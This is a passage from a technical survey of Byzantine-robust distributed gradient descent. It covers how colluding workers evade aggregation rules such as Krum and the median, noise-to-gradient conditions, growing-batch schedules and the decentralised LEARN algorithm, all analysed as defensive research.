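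Krum is vulnerable for a different reason. Two honest vectors both contain noise, so the expected squared distance between them is 2σ²/B. The false vector sits at a fixed offset from the mean and has almost no noise, so its expected squared distance from an honest vector is about (1 + z²)σ²/B. When z is below 1, the false vector is therefore closer to the honest vectors, on average, than they are to each other. The other colluders send identical copies at distance zero, which further improves its Krum score. If Krum selects the false vector, the server's result is off by about zσ/√B, so a larger batch leaves the attacker less room.

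Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about 20% of them corrupt, and a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 45% with a version of the trimmed mean, and 52% with Bulyan, which selects vectors by applying Krum repeatedly and then takes their trimmed mean. These figures must be relative, since the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy fell least with the plain average, by 28%, because averaging dilutes the shift among all the workers, but the plain average offers no protection against cruder attacks.

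The attack did less damage on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. When all workers shifted their results by one standard deviation and the server used no defence, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10. Baruch and colleagues put this down to the difficulty of the tasks. On an easy task, the workers soon agree on the direction of the gradient, so an attacker has less variation in which to hide a change.

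An attacker who only wants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answer, needs even less room. With 12 corrupt workers and z = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attackers' chosen answer for 81% of images with a bright patch in one corner when the server used the trimmed mean, and for 95% when it used Krum. Accuracy on ordinary images was 55.6% with the trimmed mean and 52.5% with Krum, which someone would recognise as low only if they knew what accuracy to expect.

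*Fall of Empires*, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, describes an attack on the inner product between the server's aggregated gradient and the true gradient. The colluding workers send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number, such as −0.1. If the aggregation rule lets this vector dominate, the inner product becomes negative and the model moves in a direction that increases the loss, even though the vector is short and looks harmless.

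Whether the attack works depends on the noise-to-gradient ratio. The false vector lies about 1.1‖∇F(θ)‖ from the honest mean, and a typical honest vector lies σ/√B from it. In the running example, σ/√B is 2. When the true gradient has norm 10, the false vector is 11 from the mean, more than five times as far as a typical honest vector, and a robust rule can easily remove it. When the norm is 1, the false vector is 1.1 from the mean, closer than most honest ones. An attack that fails at the start of training can therefore succeed near the end.

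El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) report in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* that two recent attacks often kept a model from even fitting its training data. They say the main weakness of the defences of the time was that they needed low noise. Karimireddy and colleagues tested both attacks with 32 examples per worker, and noted that such a small batch makes the attacks harder to withstand.

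### The older condition on the noise-to-gradient ratio

Blanchard and colleagues, in their 2017 work on Krum, did not bound the aggregation error. They required the expected output of the rule to point within an acute angle of the true gradient, and they also bounded the size of its random fluctuations. A rule meets the requirement on direction if its expected output lies within some distance of the true gradient, and that distance is shorter than the gradient itself. For the usual rules, the distance is at most a factor κ times the noise, which leads to the condition

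κ × ratio ≤ 1, where the ratio is that of noise to gradient.

Strictly speaking, κ × ratio has to be slightly less than 1 for the angle to be acute. The factor κ depends on the rule, n and f.

For the coordinate-wise median, κ = √(n − f). Honest workers are in the majority, so in each coordinate the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Its error in that coordinate is therefore no larger than the largest error of any honest worker, and the square of that largest error is at most the sum of all the honest workers' squared errors. Summing over the coordinates gives an expected squared error of at most (n − f)σ²/B, whose square root is √(n − f) times the noise, σ/√B.

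*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) gives κ = 2f/(n − f) for minimum-diameter averaging. The rule averages a group of n − f vectors that is no wider than the honest group and contains at most f false vectors, so each false vector can pull the average only a limited distance. Since f is less than half of n, κ is always below 2.

Krum has the most complicated factor:

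κ = √( 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] ).

The table gives the resulting limits for 18 workers.

| Rule | Largest ratio allowed, f = 1 | Largest ratio allowed, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 8.5 | 1.3 |

With five attackers, minimum-diameter averaging tolerates a ratio about fifteen times as high as Krum does, which partly makes up for its slow computation. The limit for the median rises slightly with more attackers, but this is only a side effect of a crude proof, whose bound grows with the number of honest workers.

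The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run that violates it has no guarantee but may still train well, particularly against a weak attack. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, state the condition in general form and point out that the literature contains no necessary condition, so it was the only theoretical test available. For the median, the condition is stricter than necessary partly because the proof assumes that the median is as bad as the worst honest value in every coordinate at once, which hardly ever happens. A run that meets the condition has a guarantee only about its expected direction, and random errors can still slow it down.

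The condition also assumes that the data are identically distributed. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) notes this limitation for Krum and Bulyan. Noise that workers add for privacy makes the condition harder to meet.

Guerraoui and colleagues set aside two other families of defence, which avoid the condition by giving the server more than the spread of the vectors to judge by. In one, the server checks the workers' gradients against its own training data. In the other, several workers process the same examples, so honest copies match exactly and the server can spot a false one. Both require data that the workers may be unwilling to share.

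### The smallest batch that meets the condition

The condition gives a minimum batch size by simple rearrangement. This is a derivation from the condition above, not a separate theorem. Start from

κσ / (√B · ‖∇F(θ)‖) ≤ 1.

Multiplying by √B and squaring gives

B ≥ κ² · σ²/‖∇F(θ)‖² = κ² × gradient noise scale.

The number of examples each worker needs per step is proportional to κ², so it depends heavily on the choice of aggregation rule. With 18 workers and five attackers, κ² is about 0.6 for minimum-diameter averaging, 13 for the median and 144 for Krum. At a noise scale of 400, each worker would need 237 examples per step with minimum-diameter averaging, 5,200 with the median and about 58,000 with Krum.

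The running example uses κ = 2. This is the median's factor with four honest workers, and it is always larger than the factor for minimum-diameter averaging.

| True gradient | Gradient noise scale | κ × ratio at B = 100 | Smallest B that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 1 | 400 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 40,000 | 40 | 160,000 |

A batch of 100 is more than enough at the start, but it meets the condition only until the true gradient falls to 4, where κ times the noise equals the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single honest worker with the same batch would reduce the gradient to about 0.46. The guarantee against attackers therefore stops holding well before ordinary training stops making progress.

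A larger fixed batch only delays this. With B = 1,600, the condition holds until the gradient falls to 1. But when η = 0.1, a run with a single honest worker ends at a ratio of about 4.4 for every fixed batch size. Averaging over several honest workers makes the final ratio higher, because the model gets closer to the minimum while each worker's noise stays the same. With κ = 2, κ × ratio therefore ends at 8.7 or more for every fixed batch size. The batch has to grow as the gradient shrinks to keep the condition satisfied.

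### Ratios measured in training

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis checked whether real training meets the condition by measuring the noise-to-gradient ratio over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier, at several batch sizes. They compared the average ratio with the limits for two rules. Minimum-diameter averaging with one declared attacker met its condition at a batch size of 32. With five, it did not meet the condition even at 256, the largest batch size they tried. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring vectors, did not meet its condition at any of the batch sizes.

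These results allow a rough estimate of the noise scale, which equals B times the squared ratio. The estimate assumes 18 workers, the number for which they quote Multi-Krum's limit of 0.08. At B = 32 the ratio was below 8.5, so the noise scale was below about 2,300 images. At B = 256 the ratio was above 1.3, so the noise scale was above about 430. This range agrees well with the noise scales McCandlish and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 in 2018, which were 400 images early in training and 2,000 on average.

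At a noise scale of 430, Krum's condition with five attackers would require each worker to average at least 62,000 images per step, about as many as the standard small image datasets contain. This supports Karimireddy and colleagues' complaint that most convergence guarantees for robust rules depend on extremely large batches or unrealistic assumptions. The condition for minimum-diameter averaging would require only about 256 images per worker at the same noise scale, and fewer than 1,400 even at the upper noise-scale estimate of 2,300.

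The measurements cover only the start of training, when the true gradient is usually largest. On CIFAR-10 the noise scale grows during training, so a batch size that barely passes in the first 100 steps will probably fail later.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also ran Baruch and colleagues' attack against minimum-diameter averaging with 20 workers. The damage became clear only when more than a fifth of the workers were Byzantine. With eight attackers, the most they allowed, accuracy was around 40%, compared with 67% without an attack. They attribute the damage to the violated condition. The results are consistent with that explanation, since the rule's limit on the ratio falls from 9.5 with one attacker to 0.75 with eight. But more attackers also do more damage for other reasons, so varying their number cannot isolate the effect of noise. A cleaner test holds the number of attackers fixed and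 changes only the batch size.

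## How fast the batch has to grow

El Mhamdi and colleagues also ran this cleaner test. They held the share of Byzantine workers at the highest value their system allowed and found that larger batches made training more robust. A defender who raises the batch size during a run also has to decide how fast to raise it, which depends on how quickly the true gradient shrinks.

### From a shrinking gradient to a schedule

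Keeping κ times the noise-to-gradient ratio at exactly 1 requires a batch of

B_t = κ²σ²/‖∇F(θ_t)‖².

If σ is constant, the batch has to grow as fast as the squared gradient shrinks, so each time the gradient halves, the batch must be four times as large.

For a strongly convex loss and noiseless steps with η = 1/L, each step multiplies the bound on the squared gradient by 1 − μ/L. To match this, the batch has to grow geometrically, by a factor of 1/(1 − μ/L) per step. With μ/L = 0.01, the batch grows by about 1% per step, so it doubles every 69 steps and grows 100-fold every 458 steps. If the squared gradient falls only as 1/t, the batch has to grow in proportion to t, so it doubles between steps 100 and 200 and again between steps 200 and 400.

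Both schedules use an upper bound on the gradient in place of the gradient itself. If the gradient falls faster than the bound, the batch will be too small to meet the condition, but the model will also be closer to the minimum than the bound guarantees.

For non-convex losses the gap is wider, because the 1/T bound applies only to the average squared gradient over the run. A run whose gradient has length 1 for 99 steps and 0.01 for one step has an average squared gradient of 0.99. Meeting the condition at that one step would take a batch 10,000 times the usual size, and nobody fixing a schedule in advance could anticipate it.

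### How much harm an undersized batch can do

Failing to meet the condition at a few steps does limited damage. Friedlander and Schmidt (2011) explain why in *Hybrid Deterministic-Stochastic Methods for Data Fitting*, a paper unrelated to security. They wanted early steps that take little computation, as small samples allow, and the accuracy of large samples. They called growing the sample a "folk" algorithm that practitioners already used without a theory.

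Let e_t be the error in the gradient that the server uses at step t. Putting ∇F + e_t into the smoothness inequality with η = 1/L makes the terms in ⟨∇F, e_t⟩ cancel, which leaves

F(θ_{t+1}) ≤ F(θ_t) − ‖∇F(θ_t)‖²/(2L) + ‖e_t‖²/(2L).

A step can raise the loss if the error is longer than the gradient, but by at most ‖e_t‖²/(2L). Friedlander and Schmidt did not assume that the error averages to zero, so the inequality also holds when attackers choose part of the error.

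This makes it possible to combine their result with the definition of a robust rule from Karimireddy and colleagues. (The combination is a short derivation, not a theorem in either paper.) The server's error is the aggregation error plus the chance error in the honest average. For identically distributed data, the expected squares of these are at most 2cασ²/B_t and σ²/((n − f)B_t). The squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, so

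E‖e_t‖² ≤ Aσ²/B_t, where A = 4cα + 2/(n − f).

For a strongly convex loss, write u_t for the expected excess loss. The inequality then becomes

u_{t+1} ≤ (1 − μ/L)u_t + Aσ²/(2LB_t).

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the error and adds new error inversely proportional to the batch size. With a constant batch size B, the bound levels off at Aσ²/(2μB). The attackers' contribution to this limit has the same form, ασ²/(μB), as the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for aggregation rules without memory.

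If the batch grows by a constant factor per step, the bound falls toward zero at the rate of noiseless training or the rate of 1/B_t, whichever is slower. With μ/L = 0.01 again, a batch that grows 0.5% per step reduces the excess loss by about 0.5% per step, and one that grows 1% reduces it by about 1%. Growth of 2% still reduces it by only about 1%, but after 1,000 steps the batch is about 400 million times its original size, compared with 21,000 times for 1% growth.

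For non-convex losses, summing the inequality over T steps gives

average of E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2L(F(θ_0) − F*)/T + (Aσ²/T) Σ_t 1/B_t.

If B_t grows in proportion to t, as in one published Byzantine-robust algorithm, the sum grows like the logarithm of T. After 10,000 steps, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 is only about 9.8, so linear growth nearly preserves the 1/T rate of noiseless training. Growing B_t in proportion to t^1.5 preserves the rate fully, because the sum then stays below a constant.

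If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the batch has to grow faster for the guarantee to cover the loss itself. Friedlander and Schmidt prove a 1/T rate for the parameters averaged over the run if the lengths of the errors have a finite sum. Since these lengths shrink as 1/√B_t, the batch has to grow faster than t².

### The norm test

These schedules depend on μ and L, which nobody knows for a neural network. Byrd, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Sample Size Selection in Optimization Methods for Machine Learning*, instead use the gradients computed during training to judge whether the batch is large enough. A step against the batch gradient g goes downhill if the error in g is shorter than g itself. They therefore ask for

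‖g − ∇F(θ)‖ ≤ δ‖g‖,

with a tolerance δ below 1. The true gradient is unknown, so their norm test replaces the squared error with an estimate of its expected value. For a single machine, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take a step against the current batch gradient.
2. At the new parameters, draw a fresh batch of the same size B and compute its average gradient g.
3. Estimate σ² by s², the sample variance of the individual gradients, added up over all coordinates.
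4. Check whether s²/B ≤ δ²‖g‖².
5. If so, keep B. If not, enlarge the batch to s²/(δ²‖g‖²).

The test in effect caps the noise-to-gradient ratio. Since the expected squared length of g is ‖∇F‖² + σ²/B, the cap is δ/√(1 − δ²). Setting the tolerance δ to 1/√(1 + κ²) makes the cap 1/κ, which is the limit for a robust rule. For κ = 2, δ is about 0.45.

In the running example, σ = 20, the true gradient is 1 and B = 100. If each measurement equals its expected value, the squared length of g is 1 + 4 = 5, so the test fails and the new batch is 400/(0.2 × 5) = 400. If the true gradient stays at 1, later tests raise the batch to 1,000, 1,429 and 1,563, approaching the 1,600 that the condition requires. The first increase is far too small because most of the measured squared length was noise.

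Byrd and colleagues tried the test on a speech-recognition problem with 168,776 training examples, with a method that also uses curvature. They began with 1% of the data and set δ = 0.5. By the 17th iteration the sample had grown to the whole data set, and most of the improvement had already happened. Their estimate of the squared error was accurate at first (0.042 against a true value of 0.040), but by the 17th iteration it was about an eighth of the true value. Too low an estimate makes the batch grow too slowly, which matters more to a defender than to someone training on trusted machines.

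If the test succeeded at every step, the gradient would shrink geometrically, and the batch would have to grow geometrically to keep passing. Chance variation in the samples means that success at every step can't be guaranteed, so Byrd and colleagues proved their theorem for a batch that grows by a fixed factor a at each step. The expected excess loss is then multiplied at each step by at most max(1 − μ/(4L), 1/a), the same pattern as in Friedlander and Schmidt's analysis.

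Later work tried to make the norm test less demanding. *Communication-Efficient Adaptive Batch Size Strategies for Distributed Local Gradient Methods* (2024) applies the test to workers that train locally between exchanges, and warns that it can increase the batch size so quickly that it defeats its own purpose. Bollapragada, Byrd and Nocedal (2017), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Stochastic Optimization*, replace the norm test with an inner product test, which checks only that the step is likely to go downhill. Noise at right angles to the gradient doesn't affect the inner product, so the batch can stay smaller. But this noise still widens the spread of honest vectors, so the norm test is better suited to robust aggregation.

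### Raising the batch instead of lowering the learning rate

Deep learning researchers proposed growing the batch as an alternative to cutting the learning rate, which engineers usually do in stages to reduce the random fluctuations of SGD. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) argued in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* that the size of these fluctuations depends on ηN/B, where η is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the total batch size. Multiplying B by five should then have the same effect as dividing η by five.

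Smith and colleagues compared three schedules on CIFAR-10. One cut the learning rate by a factor of 5 at each stage, another raised the batch size by a factor of 5, and a hybrid raised the batch size once and then cut the learning rate. The training curves were almost identical when plotted against passes through the data. In a later comparison, the usual schedule took about 80,000 updates to reach 94.3% accuracy, while the schedule with a growing batch took about 29,000 to reach 94.4%. The equivalence holds only while the batch is much smaller than the data set, so they recommend growing the batch to about a tenth of the data set and cutting the learning rate after that.

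Imaizumi and Iiduka (2025), in *Both Asymptotic and Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum using Increasing Batch Size*, later proved convergence on non-convex losses for a family of methods that includes plain SGD and several forms of momentum. The table gives their bounds, without constants, on the smallest expected squared gradient norm in K steps. The momentum weights also decay in these results.

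| Batch size | Learning rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant B | Constant | 1/K + σ²/B |
| Constant B | Decaying | (log K)/√K |
| Growing exponentially | Constant | 1/K |
| Growing exponentially | Decaying | 1/√K |

A growing batch with a constant learning rate gives the best convergence rate. *Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) reports an equivalent rate for plain SGD, with a bound on the gradient norm that shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. These bounds apply to the best step of the run, which may not be the last.

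These schedules also raise the batch after a number of epochs, not steps, and each epoch takes fewer steps as the batch grows. Suppose the batch doubles every 20 epochs and the first 20 epochs take 8,000 steps. The next 20 take 4,000 and the 20 after that take 2,000, so the total stays below 16,000 steps however long training lasts. The batch can therefore grow much faster per step than the gradient shrinks, even if the schedule looks gradual in epochs. Imaizumi and Iiduka concede that a batch growing without limit is a strong assumption, but they found that a limited increase also helped in practice.

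Kondo and Iiduka raise the learning rate along with the batch size and obtain a gradient bound that falls exponentially with the number of increases. Their theorem also caps the learning rate, so it can't keep rising indefinitely. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the gradient over the full training set ended highest with a constant batch size and a decaying learning rate. It was lower with a growing batch size, and lower still when the learning rate also rose.

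All of these results assume honest gradients whose errors average to zero. They show that training with a growing batch works well, but they don't cover training under attack.

### Linear systems with corrupted equations

A result from numerical linear algebra is closer to the Byzantine setting, because some of its data contain errors that do not average out. Shvaiko and Rebrova (2026), in *Beyond the error horizon*, solve a large system of linear equations in which every measurement is slightly noisy and a minority are badly wrong. Earlier methods could discard the bad equations, but in their analyses the noise left an error floor that neither smaller steps nor larger batches removed.

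At each step, the method measures how far every equation is from holding at the current estimate and keeps a fixed share of the equations, those with the smallest discrepancies. It then draws s_t of these at random, measures them again, and moves the estimate by the average of the resulting corrections. The second measurement is needed to remove a bias that the selection creates. An equation is more likely to be kept if its noise happens to cancel part of its discrepancy, so the noise in the kept measurements no longer averages to zero, but the noise in new measurements does.

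Let u_t be the expected squared distance from the true solution. Shvaiko and Rebrova prove that

u_{t+1} ≤ r·u_t + ν/s_t,

where r < 1 depends on the equations and the step size, and ν is the square of the step size times the square of the largest possible noise. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

u_t ≤ r^t u_0 + ν Σ_j r^{t−1−j}/s_j, with j running from 0 to t − 1.

The noise added at step j thus fades by a factor of r at every later step. If the batch grows as s_t = s_0ζ^{−t}, rounded up, with ζ between r and 1, the sum is a geometric series and

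u_t ≤ (u_0 + ν/(s_0(ζ − r))) · ζ^t.

Growing the batch size geometrically therefore makes the bound shrink geometrically. For example, with r = 0.9, u_0 = 100 and ν/s_0 = 1, a constant batch size gives a bound of 10 after 100 steps, and the bound stays there. With ζ = 0.95, the batch size grows by about 5% per step and the bound after 100 steps is 0.12.

Their experiments used 2,000 equations in 100 unknowns, with 600 of the equations corrupted. Constant batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 left relative errors of about 0.0028, 0.00085 and 0.00027, so each tenfold increase in batch size reduced the error by close to the predicted factor of √10. For the same total number of measurements, a growing batch gave a final error about one-fifth that of a shrinking step size. Part of this advantage arises because the method measures all 2,000 equations at every step, which favours taking fewer steps.

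The recursion has the same form as the one for robust aggregation, but it assumes a much weaker adversary. The corruptions are fixed before the algorithm runs. Each must also exceed a minimum size relative to the noise, so that near the solution every corrupted equation has a larger discrepancy than every clean one and the filter removes all the corrupted equations. A Byzantine worker can instead choose an error small enough to pass the filter. It could also answer honestly when the server screens the workers and lie when the server asks again.

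In one experiment, Shvaiko and Rebrova aligned the corruption with the direction in which the equations give the least information. When the corruption was small, at most about 20 times the largest possible noise, the filter did not remove the corrupted equations, and the error stalled at a level that grew with the size of the corruption.

### Why a lower learning rate is not enough

In the corrupted-equations problem, shrinking the step size also drives the error to zero, though it took more measurements than growing the batch. If cutting the step size a hundredfold steadies training as much as growing the batch a hundredfold, a defender might prefer the smaller step size because it adds no computation to any step.

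Lowering the step size η works for the equations because the filter leaves only random noise, which averages out over many small steps. A bias that attackers add at every step doesn't average out. The server moves the model by η times the sum of the true gradient and the error, so lowering η shrinks the honest part and the attackers' part by the same factor.

A one-parameter loss, ½θ², makes this concrete. Its gradient is θ, and its minimum is at zero. Suppose that attackers shift the server's result by −b at every step, and that it also contains random noise ξ_t. The update is θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(θ_t − b + ξ_t), which rearranges to

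θ_{t+1} − b = (1 − η)(θ_t − b) − ηξ_t.

The model therefore settles around b instead of zero for every learning rate η between 0 and 2. Its variance around b is η/(2 − η) times the variance of ξ_t, so lowering the learning rate reduces the scatter but not the offset from zero.

The table applies this to the running example of 16 workers, two of them Byzantine. At B = 100, the attackers' shift is again 0.5, a quarter of each honest worker's noise of 2. The noise in the average of the 14 honest gradients is 2/√14, or about 0.53.

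| Learning rate | Batch size | Where the model settles | Scatter around that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold reduces the scatter as much as increasing the batch size a hundredfold, as Smith and colleagues' rule predicts. But only the larger batch moves the model closer to the minimum, because it narrows the spread of the honest workers' gradients, which leaves attackers less room to send false gradients undetected.

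Real attackers don't have to apply a constant shift, but nothing in a single round prevents them from doing so. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that in the attack of Baruch and colleagues, the colluders' values within one step are statistically indistinguishable from those of an ordinary run, so a rule without memory cannot defend against them.

If workers do have memory, though, the variance of what they send can go to zero without a larger batch. In the momentum method of Karimireddy and colleagues, each worker keeps a running average of its gradients. A lower learning rate moves the model less between steps, so older gradients stay relevant and the average can include more of them. Their theorem uses both a lower learning rate and a smaller weight on each new gradient for longer planned runs, and the variance goes to zero as the planned length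 grows.

### Fixed and adaptive schedules

A schedule fixed in advance needs only a starting batch size and a growth rate, and attackers cannot influence either. Choosing the rate is harder. In the strongly convex case, Byrd and colleagues note that overestimating L/μ is safe, since it only means that the batch grows and the loss falls more slowly than they could. Neural networks have no such constant to estimate, so the rate has to come from trial runs.

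An adaptive schedule avoids this choice by responding to the gradient during training. Umeda and Iiduka measure the gradient over the whole training set and raise the batch each time its norm falls below the next in a series of targets. They show that the constant batch that reaches a gradient norm of ε with the least computation is

2Lησ² / ((2 − Lη)ε²).

This batch size grows as 1/ε², the same rate that robustness requires, but the sizes themselves are very different. In the running example, with L = 1, η = 0.1 and a target of 1, the formula gives a batch of 42 for a single honest worker, while a robust rule with κ = 2 needs 1,600. So a schedule tuned only for efficiency will grow the batch at the right rate for defending against Byzantine workers, but its batches may be far too small.

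In *Stochastic ADMM with batch size adaptation for nonconvex nonsmooth optimization*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2025) avoid computing a full gradient by setting the batch size in inverse proportion to the squared distance between the last two parameter vectors, up to a maximum. For plain SGD, this distance is η times the length of the gradient used, so the rule is similar to the norm test, but it takes σ as given.

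Adaptive rules are less appealing when workers may send false values, because the rules rely on measurements from those workers. Suppose the server uses its own aggregated result R in place of the true gradient and keeps the batch size unchanged as long as B ≥ κ²σ²/‖R‖². The guarantee for its aggregation rule allows attackers to shift R by as much as κσ/√B. Near a minimum, where the true gradient is almost zero, a shift of this size makes the test pass at every batch size, so the batch stops growing where it most needs to grow.

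A stricter test, requiring ‖R‖ to be at least 2κσ/√B, would help. If the shift is never longer than κσ/√B, then by the triangle inequality the true gradient is at least κσ/√B long, which is the original condition. When nobody attacks, the stricter test needs a batch about four times as large as the original condition does. Attackers can still waste computation by shortening R, which can raise that factor to nine.

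The server also needs a reliable value for σ. False vectors can make the spread look narrower, which keeps the batch small, or wider, which makes honest workers do unnecessary work. Each worker could estimate σ² from its own examples, and the server could take the median of the reported values. If most workers are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest estimates.

These repairs are simple deductions that nobody appears to have tested. A limited search found no published batch-size test designed to withstand false reports. The closest work is *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), which deals with workers that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour. It uses robustly aggregated gradients to adapt the learning rate, not the batch size. For now, a cautious server could set a minimum and a maximum growth rate in advance and let an adaptive test choose a rate within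 that range, so that false reports could neither stop the batch from growing nor make it grow out of control.

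## A decentralised algorithm with a growing batch

LEARN, an algorithm for training among machines that may be Byzantine, increases the batch size on a schedule fixed in advance, up to a set maximum. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) explains that the batch grows because the true gradient shrinks as training converges. Early estimates can be noisy, but attackers can do more harm near convergence, so every machine should then average over more examples.

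They describe their proofs as a formal version of this intuition. But in the proofs the batch grows only up to a limit, because with heterogeneous data the gradient is guaranteed to shrink only to a nonzero level.

### Learning without a trusted server

LEARN has no server. Each of n machines, called nodes, stores its own data, computes its own gradients and keeps its own copy of the model. Up to f of the nodes are Byzantine, which leaves at least h = n − f honest ones. The honest nodes' data may follow different distributions, and the loss may be non-convex.

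Without a server, a Byzantine node can send a different vector to every other node at each step, instead of a single false vector to the server. It can therefore try to make the honest nodes' copies of the model diverge from one another, as well as move them all in a wrong direction.

The network is also asynchronous, so messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. A node that waited for all n messages might wait for ever, since a Byzantine node may send nothing. Each node therefore waits for at most h messages. The attackers choose the delays and so decide which honest messages arrive too late to count. They cannot block all messages for ever, alter what honest nodes send, or impersonate them.

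As in earlier sections, the proof assumes that the losses are L-smooth and that a single example's gradient has variance at most σ². It also assumes that the losses are never negative and that the nodes have an upper bound on the initial loss, which lets them calculate the number of steps in advance.

Earlier decentralised methods assumed identical data, convex losses or weaker attackers. Two of them, ByRDiE and BRIDGE, also use each node's entire local data set at every step, so their batch size cannot grow.

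### Averaging agreement

The honest nodes need to finish each round with nearly the same vector. Exact agreement is impossible in an asynchronous network. Approximate agreement is a weaker goal, which requires only that the honest nodes' outputs lie close together and inside the region spanned by their inputs. For vectors with d coordinates, existing methods need more than f(d + 2) nodes to tolerate f Byzantine ones. A model with a million parameters would therefore need more than a million machines to tolerate a single Byzantine node.

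El-Mhamdi and colleagues drop the requirement about the region and ask only that the average of the honest vectors should not move too far. They call this averaging agreement. Let Δ(x) be the diameter of the honest nodes' starting vectors, the largest distance between any two of them, and let x̄ be their average. An algorithm solves C-averaging agreement if, for every whole number N, the honest outputs y satisfy

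E Δ(y)² ≤ Δ(x)²/4^N and E‖ȳ − x̄‖² ≤ C²Δ(x)².

N sets the precision, and raising it by one halves the disagreement that may remain. The constant C limits how far attackers can shift the average, as a multiple of the initial disagreement. The same C must hold for every N, so requiring more precision must not give attackers more influence.

Suppose there are seven nodes, one of them Byzantine, and all messages arrive on time. Three honest nodes hold 0 and three hold 4. Each honest node uses minimum-diameter averaging, so it averages the six received numbers that lie closest together. If the attacker sends 0 to everyone, every group of six has a diameter of 4, so all the groups tie. If ties are broken in the attacker's favour, each honest node drops a 4 and gets 8/6, or about 1.33. The honest nodes now agree, but their average has moved from 2 to about 1.33.

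To keep them apart, the attacker can instead send 0 to three of them and 4 to the other three. The results are then 1.33 and 2.67, so the disagreement falls from 4 to 1.33. Repeating this reduces it to 0.44. The attacker has less disagreement to exploit in every round, so its total influence on the average stays bounded however many rounds the nodes run.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms that work in asynchronous networks. One uses minimum-diameter averaging and needs n ≥ 6f + 1. Its constant C is within a fixed factor of the best possible when nearly all nodes are honest. The other combines the coordinate-wise trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol that stops a node from telling different nodes different things. It needs n ≥ 3f + 1, the smallest n for which any algorithm can work.

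### One iteration

All honest nodes generate the same starting parameters from a shared random seed. Each iteration t then has four steps.

1. Every node draws B_t examples from its own data and averages their gradients at its own current parameters.
2. The nodes run averaging agreement on these gradients with precision N = ⌈log₂ t⌉, the logarithm rounded up.
3. Every node moves its parameters against the agreed gradient, with a fixed learning rate η = ε/(12L).
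4. The nodes run averaging agreement on the resulting parameters with N = 1.

At step t, the agreement on gradients shrinks the typical disagreement between them by at least a factor of t. That takes seven halvings at step 100 and fourteen at step 10,000, so communication also grows during the run, though far more slowly than the batch.

The nodes still disagree slightly about the gradient after every step, and without the agreement on parameters these differences would add up until their models drifted apart. This drift would do less harm with a convex loss, because the average of several good models is also good. With a neural network, the average of two good models may be useless, and a gradient computed at one node's model may not suit another's.

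### The guarantee and its floor

Write F for the average of the honest nodes' losses and θ̄ for the average of their parameters. For a chosen accuracy ε, LEARN returns parameters that satisfy

E Δ(θ)² ≤ ε² and E‖∇F(θ̄)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)²C²K².

The honest models thus end close together, at a point where the typical gradient is not much longer than CK, where K is the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same parameters. If C = 1/3 and K = 3, the guaranteed upper bound on the remaining gradient's length is slightly more than 1, and no choice of ε brings that bound below 1.

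This floor follows from the agreement problem. If node j has the loss ½‖θ − x_j‖², its gradient is θ − x_j. Two nodes' gradients then differ by the distance between their vectors, so K equals Δ(x), and the gradient of the average loss is θ̄ − x̄. A learning algorithm that keeps the nodes close together and guarantees a gradient of at most about CK therefore solves averaging agreement, because it finds a point within about CΔ(x) of the honest average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent when K > 0, so a learning algorithm with a lower floor would give an agreement algorithm with a smaller C.

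They also prove that C cannot be less than 2f/h in an asynchronous network. Suppose that, of seven nodes, two honest ones hold 1, four honest ones hold 0, and the Byzantine node claims to hold 0. The attacker delays every message from one of the nodes that hold 1. The others then see five 0s and a single 1, which is also what they would see if all honest nodes held 0 and the Byzantine node had sent the 1. The only acceptable answer in that case is 0, so they must answer 0 here too. The true honest average is 2/6 = 1/3, and the initial disagreement was 1, so C is at least 1/3. Larger batches do not lower this bound, because the example contains no noise.

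### How noise enters the proof

The average model moves from θ̄_t to θ̄_{t+1} as if one machine had followed the gradient

G_t = (θ̄_t − θ̄_{t+1})/η.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call G_t the effective gradient, and their proof depends on its distance from the true gradient ∇F(θ̄_t). The version below is simplified and has different constants. All sizes are root mean squares, and σ_t = σ/√B_t is the noise in one node's gradient.

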